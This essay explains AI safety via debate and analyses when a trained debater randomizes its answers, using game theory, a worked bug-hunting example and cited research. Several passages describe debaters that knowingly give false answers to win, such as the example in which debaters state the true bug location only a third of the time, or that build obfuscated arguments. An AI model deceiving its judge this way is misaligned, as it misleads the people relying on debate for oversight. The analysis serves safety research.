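# When an AI debater randomizes over answers: uncertainty, hedging or lying

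## The debate game and three ways to read a random answer

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot check for themselves. Two AI systems, the debaters, each give an answer to the same question and argue for it, and a judge picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training the debaters by having them play this game repeatedly against copies of themselves, with a win as the reward. The judge may be a person who knows far less than either debater. The debate should make up for this gap, because each debater has a strong incentive to point out mistakes by the other that the judge would have missed.

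In games of this kind, depending on how the judge decides, a debater may do best by choosing its answer at random. On the same question, it might answer A in 60% of runs and B in 40%. An observer could interpret this pattern as uncertainty about the truth, hedging against the opponent, or lying in 40% of runs. Distinguishing between these interpretations requires the rules of the game and a little game theory.

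### The rules

In a debate, two debaters receive a question and each states an answer. The two answers may be the same. The debaters then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the whole debate and decides who wins. The reward is zero-sum, meaning one debater's win is the other's loss, and each debater maximizes its own chance of winning.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate stays on the passport question until a debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind, and it leaves out other considerations, such as beaches or the weather in February. Alice may not switch to Hawaii halfway, so Bob would win because Bali was a good enough reply to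 Alaska.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model these rules as a game with two phases. In the answering phase, both debaters commit to an answer at the same moment; in the argumentation phase, they argue. If both argue as well as possible, each pair of answers has a fixed value to each debater, which both can work out beforehand. The whole debate then reduces to a table with a row for each answer one debater could give and a column for each answer the other could give. The judge is a fixed rule that determines the numbers in the table, not a player. Neither debater sees the other's answer before choosing, so each has to guess it and may have reason to choose at random.

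Irving and colleagues point out that after training, the debate can stop once the debaters have given their answers. The user then gets an answer without any arguments, and if the debater randomizes, that answer is a single draw.

### The claim and the hope

The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Counting primes is a clear example. Alice states how many primes lie below some large number, and how many are in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too. Bob names that half, Alice splits it again, and they continue until a single number remains, which the judge can test. Refuting the lie is easier because Bob only has to point to a wrong half at each step, while Alice has to keep defending her count.

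Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. If it does hold, they hope for the stronger result that both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can in all Nash equilibria of the game. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither debater gains by changing only its own. The rules don't push either debater toward falsehood, since each picks its own answer and both may pick the same one.

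Their own evidence came from images of handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture, named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When two debaters, one arguing for the true digit and one for a false digit, took turns revealing the pixels, the true digit won on 88.9% of the images. (The figure was 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit to one false digit in advance.) That is a large gain in a toy setting, but on the remaining 11% of images some false digit beat the true one, and a debater free to choose its answer and rewarded only for winning would have had a reason to give that false digit.

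In 2020 Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater can build an argument whose flaw the opponent has no efficient way to find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) set a standard of correct answers to almost all questions in every equilibrium, and offered a protocol for problems that break down stably into subproblems. For the same class of problems, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) extended this standard to every question. One debater breaks its claim into sub-claims. The other either attacks a sub-claim or shows that errors in a few of them would overturn the whole claim, which immediately wins the debate. Under these rules honesty is a dominant strategy on each individual question, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does.

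The proof requires questions that break down robustly enough into sub-claims, and it takes the human verdict on the smallest sub-claims as given. The 2018 hope remains unproven for open-ended questions and a judge who can be fooled. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists it as a requirement that a debate protocol must meet before a safety argument can rely on that protocol.

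### Why a player would mix

A penalty kick in soccer is a small game with the same structure. The kicker shoots left or right, and the keeper has to dive before seeing where the ball goes. (Left and right are the kicker's.) Suppose the kicker scores with these chances:

| | Keeper dives left | Keeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker shoots left | 50% | 90% |
| Kicker shoots right | 80% | 20% |

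A player with a pure strategy always makes the same choice, such as shooting left or answering A. A player with a mixed strategy, or mixture, chooses at random with fixed probabilities. The support of a mixture is the set of choices with probability above zero.

No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium here. If the kicker always shoots left, the keeper dives left. The kicker then prefers to shoot right, the keeper follows, and the kicker switches back to left. In the only equilibrium, the kicker shoots left 60% of the time and the keeper dives left 70% of the time. Against that keeper, a shot scores with probability 0.62 whether it goes left (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9) or right (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2).

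A player who mixes in equilibrium does equally well with every choice in the support, and no choice outside the support does better. The payoff of a mixture is the weighted average of the payoffs of the choices in it. If one choice in the support did worse than another, the kicker could raise the average by moving some probability from the worse to the better, so the mixture could not have been an equilibrium strategy. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, prove this result for every finite game. They also prove the converse, that if every choice in each player's support is a best response to the other's strategy, the pair of strategies is an equilibrium. So a debater that answers A 60% of the time and B 40% in equilibrium wins equally often with either.

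Although the kicker is indifferent between the two sides, he shoots left 60% of the time so that the keeper has nothing to exploit. At that rate, the kicker scores 62% of the time whichever way the keeper dives. If he shot left only 50% of the time, the keeper would always dive right and hold him to 55%. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, tested the theory on real penalties and found, as it predicts, that players' success rates were statistically identical across their choices and that successive choices were independent.

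So a player's weights depend on the opponent's incentives, which is easy to get wrong. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested six language models on a two-choice game in which raising a player's own prize for one option should leave that player's mixture at 50/50. With reasoning switched on and that prize at its highest, all six took the better-paid option in at least 95% of replies. People behave in much the same way in laboratory experiments. A trained debater may also be some way from equilibrium.

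The weights can also look perverse. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, a fugitive has to cross one of three bridges while a pursuer with a gun waits at the far end of one of them. The fugitive knows that the first bridge is safe, the second carries a 10% risk of death from falling rocks and the third a 20% risk from cobras. In equilibrium, the fugitive takes the safe bridge least often, about 30% of the time, and the cobra bridge most often, about 37%, because only those weights give the pursuer no reason to prefer one bridge over another.

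A credence, by contrast, is a degree of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a person who is 80% confident that something holds and so has a credence of 0.8 in it. The fugitive is certain that the first bridge is safe, and the 30% is no one's credence that it is.

Game theorists disagree about what the probabilities in a mixture mean. Osborne and Rubinstein discuss several interpretations and object to most of them. The probabilities could describe a player who deliberately randomizes, or a large population in which each member sticks to one choice. They could also be other players' beliefs about someone who in fact makes one definite choice. In that case the 60% is a credence, but it is the opponent's credence about the player's choice. *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* combines deliberate randomization with the opponent's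 belief. In its account, the player randomizes to conceal its choice, and the opponent is also unsure which randomization the player will use.

### Uncertainty, hedge, lie

Suppose a program crashes and we ask a trained debater where the bug is. In a hundred runs, it answers "in the parser" sixty times and "in the database driver" forty times.

The debater may be unsure. Suppose it assigns probability 0.6 to the parser and 0.4 to the driver, and gives each answer with that probability. An engineer who knew this could ask many times, estimate the probabilities from the answers, and search the parser first while keeping the driver in mind. An engineer who asks only once gets a guess with no warning that it is one. Whether a model of debate allows for this kind of uncertainty depends on its assumptions. In Kovařík and Carey's basic version, the debaters see the true state of the world, so they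 can't be unsure, though an extension covers debaters with partial information. We can't assume that a trained system knows the true state.

The debater may instead know where the bug is (its credence is close to 1) and mix as a hedge. If an opponent could count on hearing "the parser", it would choose the answer that beats "the parser" in front of this judge. Mixing removes that advantage. In that case, the 60/40 split reflects which arguments this judge falls for, and the engineer learns nothing from it about the bug. The more frequent answer may even be the worse one, as with the fugitive's bridges. A better judge might stop the debater from mixing, but more knowledge would not, because the debater already knows the answer.

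On the bluntest reading, which leaves out the opponent, the debater is lying at a fixed rate. It knows that the bug is in the parser, but says something else in 40 runs out of 100. An engineer who believed this would not only discount this answer by 40% but also trust the debater less on other questions, because it may knowingly give false answers there too, where nobody is counting them. Asking a hundred times and taking the majority answer would identify the parser here, but only because the debater gives the true answer in most runs.

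A random answer can be both a hedge and a lie, since a debater could say something false in order to be hard to predict. But a debater can hedge without lying when more than one answer is right. If Alaska and Bali are equally good vacations, for example, it can alternate between them without saying anything false.

It also matters whether the fixed share is of questions or of runs of a single question. A protocol that guarantees correct answers to almost all questions still allows a debater to give the same false answer every time on the rest. On each of those questions the debater plays a pure strategy, so asking again reveals nothing. In the parser example, the debater lies on some runs of one question, so repeating the question at least reveals that the answers disagree.

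### A random answer and a stated probability

Drawing the answer "in the parser" with probability 0.6 is different from answering "in the parser with probability 0.6, in the driver with probability 0.4". The second is a single answer that states probabilities, and a debater could give it on every run, which would make it a pure strategy with no randomness. Someone who hears only the drawn answer gets one location and no sign of doubt. Stating the probabilities gives the listener the whole distribution and the opponent a claim to attack.

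The debate game can allow such answers. Kovařík and Carey let the permitted answers be probability distributions. Irving and colleagues suggest making debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it has overstated it. They also want the judge to reward a debater that admits ignorance, if it can defend the claim that ignorance is justified.

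Language models can describe a distribution correctly and still fail to sample from it. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked a small model to flip a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, and the model put a probability of 67.8% on heads. Yet for five of six common families of distribution, the same model could state the family and its parameters correctly. Foster found that none of the six models reliably chose at prescribed probabilities without a random number tool. In one version of the two-choice game, where equilibrium called for an even split, Gemma 4 picked whichever option came first in the prompt in all 1,440 replies. The totals came out at 50/50 only because Foster had swapped the order in half the prompts. A 60/40 split pooled over differently worded prompts could likewise come from a fixed response to each wording, in which case there would be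 no mixture to interpret.

Whether the probabilities a model states are more informative than the ones it samples from seems to depend on the question. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that most general-purpose models predict how a population of people will respond more accurately when they state the distribution than when researchers sample answers from them one at a time. But for judging whether a model's own answer is correct, a review by Steyvers and Peters, summarized in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), found that the confidence models put into words is less reliable and more prone to overconfidence than the confidence measured from their token probabilities (the chances they assign to each next piece of text).

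## Checking whether the game makes a debater mix

Before interpreting a debater's 60/40 split, we should check whether the game gives the debater any reason to randomize, because often it doesn't. We do this by looking at how each possible answer fares against every other answer in front of the judge.

### The answering phase as a matrix

Kovařík and Carey can reduce a debate to a table with one number for each pair of answers because each debater hears everything the other says. That makes the argumentation phase a zero-sum game with perfect information, like chess. All Nash equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give a player the same expected payoff, called the value of the game, and this value is the number in the table.

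The table is also symmetric if a coin toss decides who argues first and the rules treat both debaters alike. If the debaters swap answers, they also swap payoffs. For example, if "Alaska" is worth 0.2 against "Bali", then "Bali" is worth −0.2 against "Alaska", and every answer is worth 0 against itself. The answering phase is therefore a symmetric zero-sum matrix game, in which both players choose from the same list and neither has a built-in advantage. A debater that plays an equilibrium strategy wins at least half the time on average, whatever its opponent does.

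When the reward is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, each entry in the table is a win margin, which is the chance that one answer beats another minus the chance that it loses. An answer that wins 60% of its debates against another has a margin of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The entries are for debates in which both sides argue as well as possible. Real debaters argue less well, and their win rates will shift as they improve.

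Kovařík and Carey use the same framework to define a good debate. They assign each answer a distance from the truth, which can be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. A debate is truth-promoting if, in every possible world and every Nash equilibrium, every answer that could win has distance 0. This standard is strict because a debater fails it however rarely it gives a false answer, so one that does so in one run out of a hundred fails just like one that always lies. A debater that mixes between two true answers passes. Kovařík and Carey also define a looser version that averages the error over worlds and runs, under which the occasional lie would add only about 0.01.

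### A pure equilibrium needs an unbeaten answer

An answer is unbeaten if it beats every other answer more than half the time. (Voting theorists call this a Condorcet winner.) Whether the debaters mix depends on whether such an answer exists. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved this for a game of the same form in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. Their game comes from a method of training chatbots, in which two language models respond to the same prompt and each tries to write the response that human raters prefer. The share of raters who prefer one response to another replaces the chance that one answer beats another in the debate.

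Assume that no two answers tie at exactly 50%. Then a pure equilibrium exists if and only if some answer is unbeaten, and the only equilibrium is then for both players to always give that answer. If no answer is unbeaten, every equilibrium strategy mixes at least three answers. Duersch and colleagues showed in 2012 when a pure equilibrium exists in symmetric zero-sum games, and Liu and colleagues added that it is unique. The theorem by Liu and colleagues describes training in the limit where any penalty for moving away from a reference policy shrinks to zero.

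The proof uses the game's symmetry. Any strategy, mixed or pure, wins exactly half the time against itself. If a strategy is part of some equilibrium, it wins at least half the time against any strategy, so both debaters using it is also an equilibrium.

Suppose a debater always gives answer A in some equilibrium. Then both debaters always giving A is also an equilibrium, so no other answer can win more than half the time against A, or a debater would switch to it. Since there are no ties, A beats every other answer and is unbeaten. Conversely, if A is unbeaten, a debater facing A can't do better than giving A too, so both debaters always giving A is an equilibrium. It is the only one. Against any mixture that includes other answers, A wins half the time against itself and more than half the time against the others, so a debater would gain by switching to A.

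The same reasoning shows why a mixture needs three answers. If an opponent mixed only A and B, and A beat B, then A would win more than half the time against that mixture and B less than half, so the debater would drop B.

A yes/no question gives the debaters no reason to mix unless the two answers win equally often. If one answer wins even slightly more often, both debaters always give it, whether or not it is true. For example, if "no" is false but beats "yes" in 51% of debates, both debaters always say "no".

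So in a game without ties, the debater that blamed the parser in 60 runs and the database driver in 40 can't be playing an equilibrium hedge, even if the debaters were free to give other answers. A mixture of exactly two answers is a reason to suspect a tie, unfinished training or some other influence on the debater's probabilities.

A cycle is a set of answers in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If there is no unbeaten answer, there must be a cycle, because the list is finite and moving repeatedly from an answer to one that beats it eventually leads back to an answer already visited. But a cycle doesn't have to cause mixing. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats them with 53%, 52% and 51%, so both players always give the fourth.

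When the players mix, they use only answers from the top group, the smallest set whose members all beat every answer outside it. They use all three answers in a group of three, but may leave some out of a larger group. In another example by Liu and colleagues, four answers form a cycle, and in equilibrium the players give three of them a third of the time each. They never give the fourth, although it beats one of those three in two thirds of comparisons.

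With three responses, a simulation by Liu and colleagues found cycles, which leave no response unbeaten, for about 6% of the possible ways to divide raters among the six rankings. With many responses, cycles become hard to avoid. If three raters each rank all the responses at random, the chance that one is unbeaten falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of responses, and with a large panel it falls faster. The same rates hold if some responses are more popular than others, within fixed limits.

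These rates don't carry over directly to debate. Raters with random tastes have no reason to agree, whereas in debate we hope the truth has an advantage over every falsehood. Still, an open-ended question allows very many answers, and the truth has to beat all the false ones. Liu and colleagues also welcome mixing because it preserves minority preferences in a chatbot's answers. On a question of fact, though, a debater that mixes sometimes gives a false answer.

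### Three answers in a cycle

Take the crashing program again, now with three possible answers. The bug is in the parser; call this answer T, for the truth. A false answer, L1, blames the database driver, and another, L2, blames a faulty memory chip. Suppose that T beats L1 in 80% of debates, L1 beats L2 in 70%, and L2 beats T in 60%. The win margins are as follows:

| | Against T | Against L1 | Against L2 |
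|---|---|---|---|
| T (parser) | 0 | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| L1 (driver) | −0.6 | 0 | +0.4 |
| L2 (memory chip) | +0.2 | −0.4 | 0 |

A fairly sensible judge could have preferences like these if it compares the answers on three considerations and tends to side with whichever does better on two of them. The parser changed last week, the driver last month and the chip not at all, which favors the parser, then the driver, then the chip. The last lines of the error log name the driver and contain a memory warning but don't mention the parser, which favors the driver, then the chip, then the parser. The crash comes and goes, which is typical of a bad chip, possible for a parser that fails on unusual input, and odd for a driver that every query uses. The parser then beats the driver on two of the three considerations, the driver beats the chip on two, and the chip beats the parser on two.

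Each of the three answers loses to another, so both debaters have to mix all three. In equilibrium, each answer must have the same expected margin against the opponent's mixture, and by symmetry that margin is zero. For T, the expected gain against L1 must cancel the expected loss against L2. So 0.6 times the probability of L1 equals 0.2 times the probability of L2, which makes L2 three times as likely as L1. For L1, 0.4 times the probability of L2 must equal 0.6 times the probability of T, which makes T two thirds as likely as L2. Since the probabilities add up to one, they must be 1/3 for T, 1/6 for L1 and 1/2 for L2.

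Both debaters know that the bug is in the parser, but they say so only a third of the time. A debater that always told the truth would lose 60% of its debates against an opponent that always blamed the chip. The debate isn't truth-promoting, since the mixture includes both lies. It also does badly by the looser standard, because two thirds of the winning answers are false. Every answer in the mixture wins half of its debates, so the winning answers come in the same proportions as the answers given.

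In any three-answer cycle, the probability of each answer is proportional to the win margin between the other two. Here L1 beats L2 by a margin of 0.4, and the three margins total 1.2, so the truth is played 33% of the time. If the debaters learn to refute L1 better, so that the truth beats it 90% of the time instead of 80%, the truth's share falls to 29%. This happens because L1 has become a worse choice, and L1 is the only answer that beats L2, which beats the truth.

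The mixture can also appear very suddenly. Here is the equilibrium for different win rates of L2 over T, with the other two win rates fixed:

| L2 beats T in | T | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% of debates | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 51% | 39% | 2% | 59% |
| 60% | 33% | 17% | 50% |
| 80% | 25% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 20% | 50% | 30% |

When L2 beats T 49% of the time, no answer beats T more than half the time, and both debaters always give T. They give it only about 39% of the time once L2's win rate reaches 51%. The drop happens at exactly 50%, where any mixture of T and L2 with at least 40% on T is an equilibrium strategy. As L2 gets better at beating T, the debaters also give L2 less often, because they give L1 more often to counter it.

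If the best reply to the truth won 51% of debates, a debater that always told the truth would still win 49%. Training would push it away from the truth only weakly, so it might stay well short of the new equilibrium for a long time. A penalty for leaving a reference policy also makes the mixture change gradually, rather than suddenly, as a win rate crosses 50%. I would therefore treat a calculated mixture as a rough guide whenever one of the win rates is close to 50%.

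### Mixing without a reason

A debater can also randomize because it doesn't matter which answer it gives. Kovařík and Carey show this in a toy model they call feature debate. The world is a list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, and the correct answer to the question is also a number between 0 and 1 that depends on them. Each debater gives an answer, and then they take turns truthfully revealing features, up to a limit. The judge starts with correct background probabilities, updates them properly on each revealed feature and arrives at an estimate of the answer. A debater loses reward in proportion to the distance between its own answer and the judge's estimate, and gains in proportion to the opponent's distance.

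The debater with the higher answer tries to push the estimate up, and the other tries to push it down. Whoever argues second has the advantage of the last word. Under best play, the estimate therefore ends at a high value if the debater pushing up goes second and at a low value if the other does. When a coin toss decides the order, every answer between these two values is optimal, and so is every mixture of these answers.

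Suppose the interval runs from 0.3 to 0.7 and the debaters answer 0.4 and 0.6. If the debater answering 0.6 speaks last, the judge ends at 0.7. That is 0.1 from 0.6 and 0.3 from 0.4, so the debater answering 0.6 gains 0.2. In the other order it loses 0.2. The last speaker always gains the gap between the two answers, and because a coin toss decides the order, each debater's average gain is zero. A debater could therefore choose 0.4 on some runs and 0.6 on others without gaining or losing anything on average.

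In such a case the probabilities carry no information even about the game. The game fixes them at 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2 in the parser example, but in feature debate they could be anything within the interval, which can be large. Kovařík and Carey describe a judge who is asked whether an odd number of features have the value 1 and who expects most features to be 0. The judge confidently changes its mind after each revealed 1, and if the debate is too short to reveal all the relevant features, the interval covers every possible answer from 0 to 1. When the features are independent pieces of evidence, the interval shrinks to a single optimal answer.

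Swapping the speaking order is a simple test for this kind of indifference. Kovařík and Carey suggest that if the swap changes the payoffs greatly, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting. The largest possible error is at least half the width of the interval, wherever the truth lies.

Debaters may also mix because of the speaking order. If the same debater always argues second, it wants its answer to be far from its opponent's, while the opponent wants the answers to be close. The second debater therefore chooses between the two ends of the interval with equal probability. This is a real hedge over only two answers, which the theorem about unbeaten answers would rule out in a symmetric game without ties. Deciding the speaking order by coin toss removes this reason to mix.

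### Self-play that goes in circles

A debater that never randomizes can look mixed if we pool its answers across training. Suppose each new version of the debater in the parser example learns to beat the version before it. The answers then cycle from T to L2 to L1 and back to T. Each version plays a pure strategy, but each answer makes up a third of the record of the whole run. If each version instead learns to beat the complete record so far, the shares gradually approach the equilibrium values of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, even though each version still plays a pure strategy.

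The mathematical guarantees for this kind of training often apply only to the record of play. *AI safety by debate via regret minimization* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) treats debate as a game that two players repeat many times. A player's regret here is how much more it would have earned by replacing one of its choices with another every time it made that choice. The paper gives an algorithm that keeps this regret small, and shows that if both players use it, the record of their joint play comes close to a correlated equilibrium, a distribution over pairs of choices in which neither player would gain by swapping one of its choices for another. In a zero-sum game, the frequencies of each player's choices in the record then come close to a Nash equilibrium strategy. The result doesn't guarantee that the last version of either debater is close to such a strategy.

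The algorithm is itself a source of randomness. Hazan (2023), in *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*, a talk on this work, says a debate has at least 2^1,000 strategies. In a game that large, no efficient method can keep regret low if the AI only looks for the best reply to past play. Adding random noise to the search solves this problem. Hazan mentions that one could add it to the judge's probabilities or the debater's output scores, though he calls the algorithm "not yet practical". A debater trained this way might vary its answers because of the noise, even when a question has an unbeaten answer.

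To tell these cases apart, researchers can save several versions of the debater during training and ask each one the same question many times. If each version always gives the same answer but the answer differs between versions, self-play is cycling between answers. The user of the finished system will then get the same answer every time, and which answer that is depends on when training happened to stop.

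### How often judges prefer in cycles

Forced mixing requires a judge whose preferences form a cycle. Several groups have looked for such cycles in language models, though outside debates, by having the model judge which of two finished responses to a request is better.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare three models' responses, in pairs, to open-ended instructions from the AlpacaEval collection. They showed each pair in both orders, since judges often favor a response for its position. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed a cycle on 4% of the instructions when the three models clearly differed in ability, and on 8.5% when all three were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences formed a cycle on 21% to 23% of the instructions in all cases. Choosing at random within each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the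 time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was barely better than chance by this measure.

Position bias partly explains these cycles. For over 96% of instructions, GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdict depended on the order of the answers in at least one comparison. But GPT-4-Turbo also produced some cycles on instructions where the order didn't affect its verdicts. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but made cycles more common.

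Later measurements vary widely. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, report 68% for Qwen2.5-Max, but this is the share of responses that belong to some group connected by cycles, and they treated a pair as tied if the verdict changed with the order. A few cycles and ties can draw many responses into one group, so the figure isn't comparable with the others. According to the research summary in *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), cycles are common, differ between models and tasks, and get worse with weaker judges. They are also most likely among options of nearly equal quality, which *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) describes as a long-established result in voting theory.

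Xu and colleagues found no cycles when they compared 20 models by their win rates averaged over all instructions. This is only limited reassurance about debate, because debaters choose an answer for each question separately. Xu and colleagues also criticize their count of cycles for treating a win rate of 49% like one of 0%. But it is the right count for predicting whether debaters mix, because the equilibrium changes at exactly 50%.

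The larger problem is that these judges heard no arguments. In a debate, an opponent could point out the flaw that made the judge prefer a worse response, which might break a cycle. Arguments could also create a cycle, if the best case against the truth works only for a particular lie. The responses also came from models trying to answer well. A debater trained to win would search for the answer that its judge finds hardest to reject, and three ordinary responses are weak evidence of what it would find. Finally, the judges are old, and stronger ones may produce fewer cycles, although the results for Llama-4 and Gemini-2.5 show that a newer model isn't always more consistent.

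The direct way to check is to assign the answers, have trained debaters argue every pair many times, and look for an answer that wins more than half of its debates against each of the others. This is feasible for a short list of answers, but estimating a single win rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 9,600 debates. In the parser example, an error of one percentage point could hide the difference between a debater that always tells the truth and one that usually doesn't.

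## Testing whether the mixture expresses uncertainty

In the parser example, the debaters know where the bug is and mix because the judge's preferences form a cycle. We can test whether a mixture can also express uncertainty with the opposite case, in which the judge always finds the truth but the debaters are unsure of it. A debater in this position gives its best guess every time instead of mixing.

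### Why an unsure debater doesn't mix

Suppose a debater has credence 0.7 that the bug is in the parser and 0.3 that it is in the database driver. If the two debaters give different answers, the judge picks the true one. If they give the same answer, each wins half the time.

If the bug is in the parser, switching from "driver" to "parser" raises the debater's chance of winning by 0.5 whatever the opponent says (from 0 to 0.5 if the opponent says "parser", and from 0.5 to 1 if the opponent says "driver"). If the bug is in the driver, switching lowers the chance by 0.5. The average gain is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the debater should always say "parser".

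The same is true of longer lists of answers if the judge tosses a coin when neither answer is true. The win margin between two answers is then the difference between their credences. With credences of 0.7 for the parser, 0.2 for the driver and 0.1 for the memory chip, the parser has a margin of 0.5 over the driver and 0.6 over the chip. Credences put the answers in a single order, so they can't beat each other in a cycle, and the answer with the highest credence is unbeaten.

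In *Why Be Random?*, Icard (2019) makes the general point that, for anyone with definite credences, no mixture has a higher expected payoff than the best choice in it. This assumes that the choice doesn't affect the state of the world. It does in Icard's example of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who learns your probabilities before moving, where the best strategy is to be as unpredictable as possible.

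The parser example is like this if opponents learn from a debater's past answers. Against such opponents, a debater that always gives the same answer wins at most 40% of its debates, while the equilibrium mixture wins 50%. But the bug's location doesn't depend on what the debater says, so a debater that is unsure only about the bug gains nothing by being unpredictable.

Someone who can't put a single number on their uncertainty may be an exception. *On the normative status of mixed strategies* (Zollman, 2020) describes a traveler who knows only that the chance of a flight delay is between 20% and 70%, and who picks the option with the best worst case. She may strictly prefer a coin toss to either itinerary. Similarly, if a debater's credence in the parser is anywhere from 40% to 70%, answering "parser" guarantees only a 40% chance of being right and "driver" only 30%, while tossing a fair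 coin guarantees 50%.

Even this mixture would reveal little about the debater's credences, because the best mixture is still 50/50 for a credence range of 0.1 to 0.9. Zollman also objects that after the coin lands, the traveler considers herself worse off than before the toss and would rather toss again. Debate training rewards the average win rate, not the worst case, so it gives a debater no reason to adopt such a rule.

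Icard defends randomizing for agents with limited memory, even if they are otherwise ideal. Randomizing can also help a system explore during reinforcement learning. For example, the system might choose each option with a probability proportional to how good it seems. Exploring helps with later choices, like trying a new dish at a restaurant you will visit again. A debater may need to explore during training, so a mixture in the finished system could be left over from that exploration.

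### Sampling in proportion to credence

A debater could still match its frequencies to its credences, saying "parser" in 70% of runs because its credence in the parser is 0.7. Psychologists call this probability matching. The debater gives each answer with probability p, and that answer is right with probability p, so its overall chance of being right is Σp², the sum of the squared credences. For credences of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, that is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54. If the debater always gave its best guess, it would be right with probability 0.70.

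Matching never does better than the best guess, because Σp² is an average of the credences, weighted by the credences. The two do equally well only if all the answers in the support have the same credence. For example, if 60% of the slots on a roulette wheel are red and 40% are white, guessing red on all five of five spins gets 3 right on average. Guessing three reds and two whites may seem sensible, but it gets only 2.6 right on average.

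Before a judge who finds the truth, a matching debater wins 42% of debates against an opponent that always gives the best guess, with an average margin of 0.54 − 0.70 = −0.16. Self-play should therefore remove matching, though slowly when the credences are nearly even. For example, with credences of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, matching still wins about 47% of debates.

Language models start debate training with something like a habit of probability matching. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its loss is lowest when its probabilities match the frequencies in the data. The model then draws its answers from those probabilities. A 70/30 split could therefore reflect real uncertainty from before debate training, even though the game doesn't reward expressing it this way.

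### Paying for stated probabilities

To learn a debater's credences, we can let it answer with a probability distribution and score that distribution according to which answer turns out to be true. The scoring rule is proper if the debater maximizes its expected score by stating its actual credences. Under the two rules below, stating anything else gives a lower expected score. In both, p is the debater's credences and r is the probabilities it states.

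The quadratic rule pays 2rᵢ − Σr² when answer i is true. The expected payment is

2Σpr − Σr² = Σp² − Σ(p − r)².

The debater can't change the first term on the right. The second is the squared distance between its stated probabilities and its credences, so its average score is highest when they match. With credences of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it averages 0.54 by reporting them honestly and 0.40 by claiming certainty in the parser.

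The logarithmic rule pays ln rᵢ, the natural logarithm of the probability stated for the true answer. By stating r instead of p, the debater loses on average

Σp ln(p/r),

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its credences and its stated probabilities. This can't be negative. Since ln x is at most x − 1, the sum Σp ln(r/p) is at most Σ(r − p), which is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to one. The two are equal only if r = p for every answer. In the example, honesty earns −0.80 on average, while stating 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 earns −0.97. Claiming certainty risks an infinite loss, so a designer would need to put a limit on the penalty.

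Either rule can be used in a zero-sum debate if each debater receives its own score minus its opponent's. The opponent's score doesn't depend on what the debater states, so subtracting it doesn't change which statement is best. Each debater therefore does best by stating its credences, whatever the opponent does, and the only equilibrium is for both to do so.

That equilibrium is pure, so the debater states 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on every run. It would score lower by randomizing. For example, if it drew one answer in proportion to its credences and claimed certainty in it, it would average only 0.08 under the quadratic rule. So if a well-trained debater states different probabilities on different runs, its credences must have changed between runs.

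Other payments that look reasonable don't work. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the debater states a probability r for the parser. It loses the absolute distance between r and the outcome, which is 1 if the bug is in the parser and 0 if it isn't. With a credence of 0.7, its expected loss is

0.7(1 − r) + 0.3r = 0.7 − 0.4r.

This is lowest at r = 1, where it is 0.30, compared with 0.42 for the honest report of 0.7. A debater does best by reporting 1 for any credence above one half and 0 for any credence below it. In general, absolute distance rewards a debater for stating the median of its beliefs, which for a yes/no outcome is 0 or 1. Feature debate also uses a distance, but measures it from the judge's estimate, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so answers in between can be optimal there.

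The debaters' rewards must depend on the size of the difference between their scores, not only on whose score is better. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the bug is in the parser, and the debater with the better score simply wins. If one debater states 0.70 for the parser and the other states 0.71, the second scores better whenever the bug is in the parser, so it wins 70% of the time. Each debater gains by going slightly above the other, until both state 1 and report only their best guess.

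A scoring rule also reveals a debater's credences only about the outcome that determines the score. If that outcome is the judge's verdict, and the judge blames the chip 60% of the time, a debater that knows the bug is in the parser should still report 0.6 for the chip. If the debater's arguments can influence the verdict, it also has a reason to push the verdict toward its own report, and the proof that honest reporting is best no longer holds.

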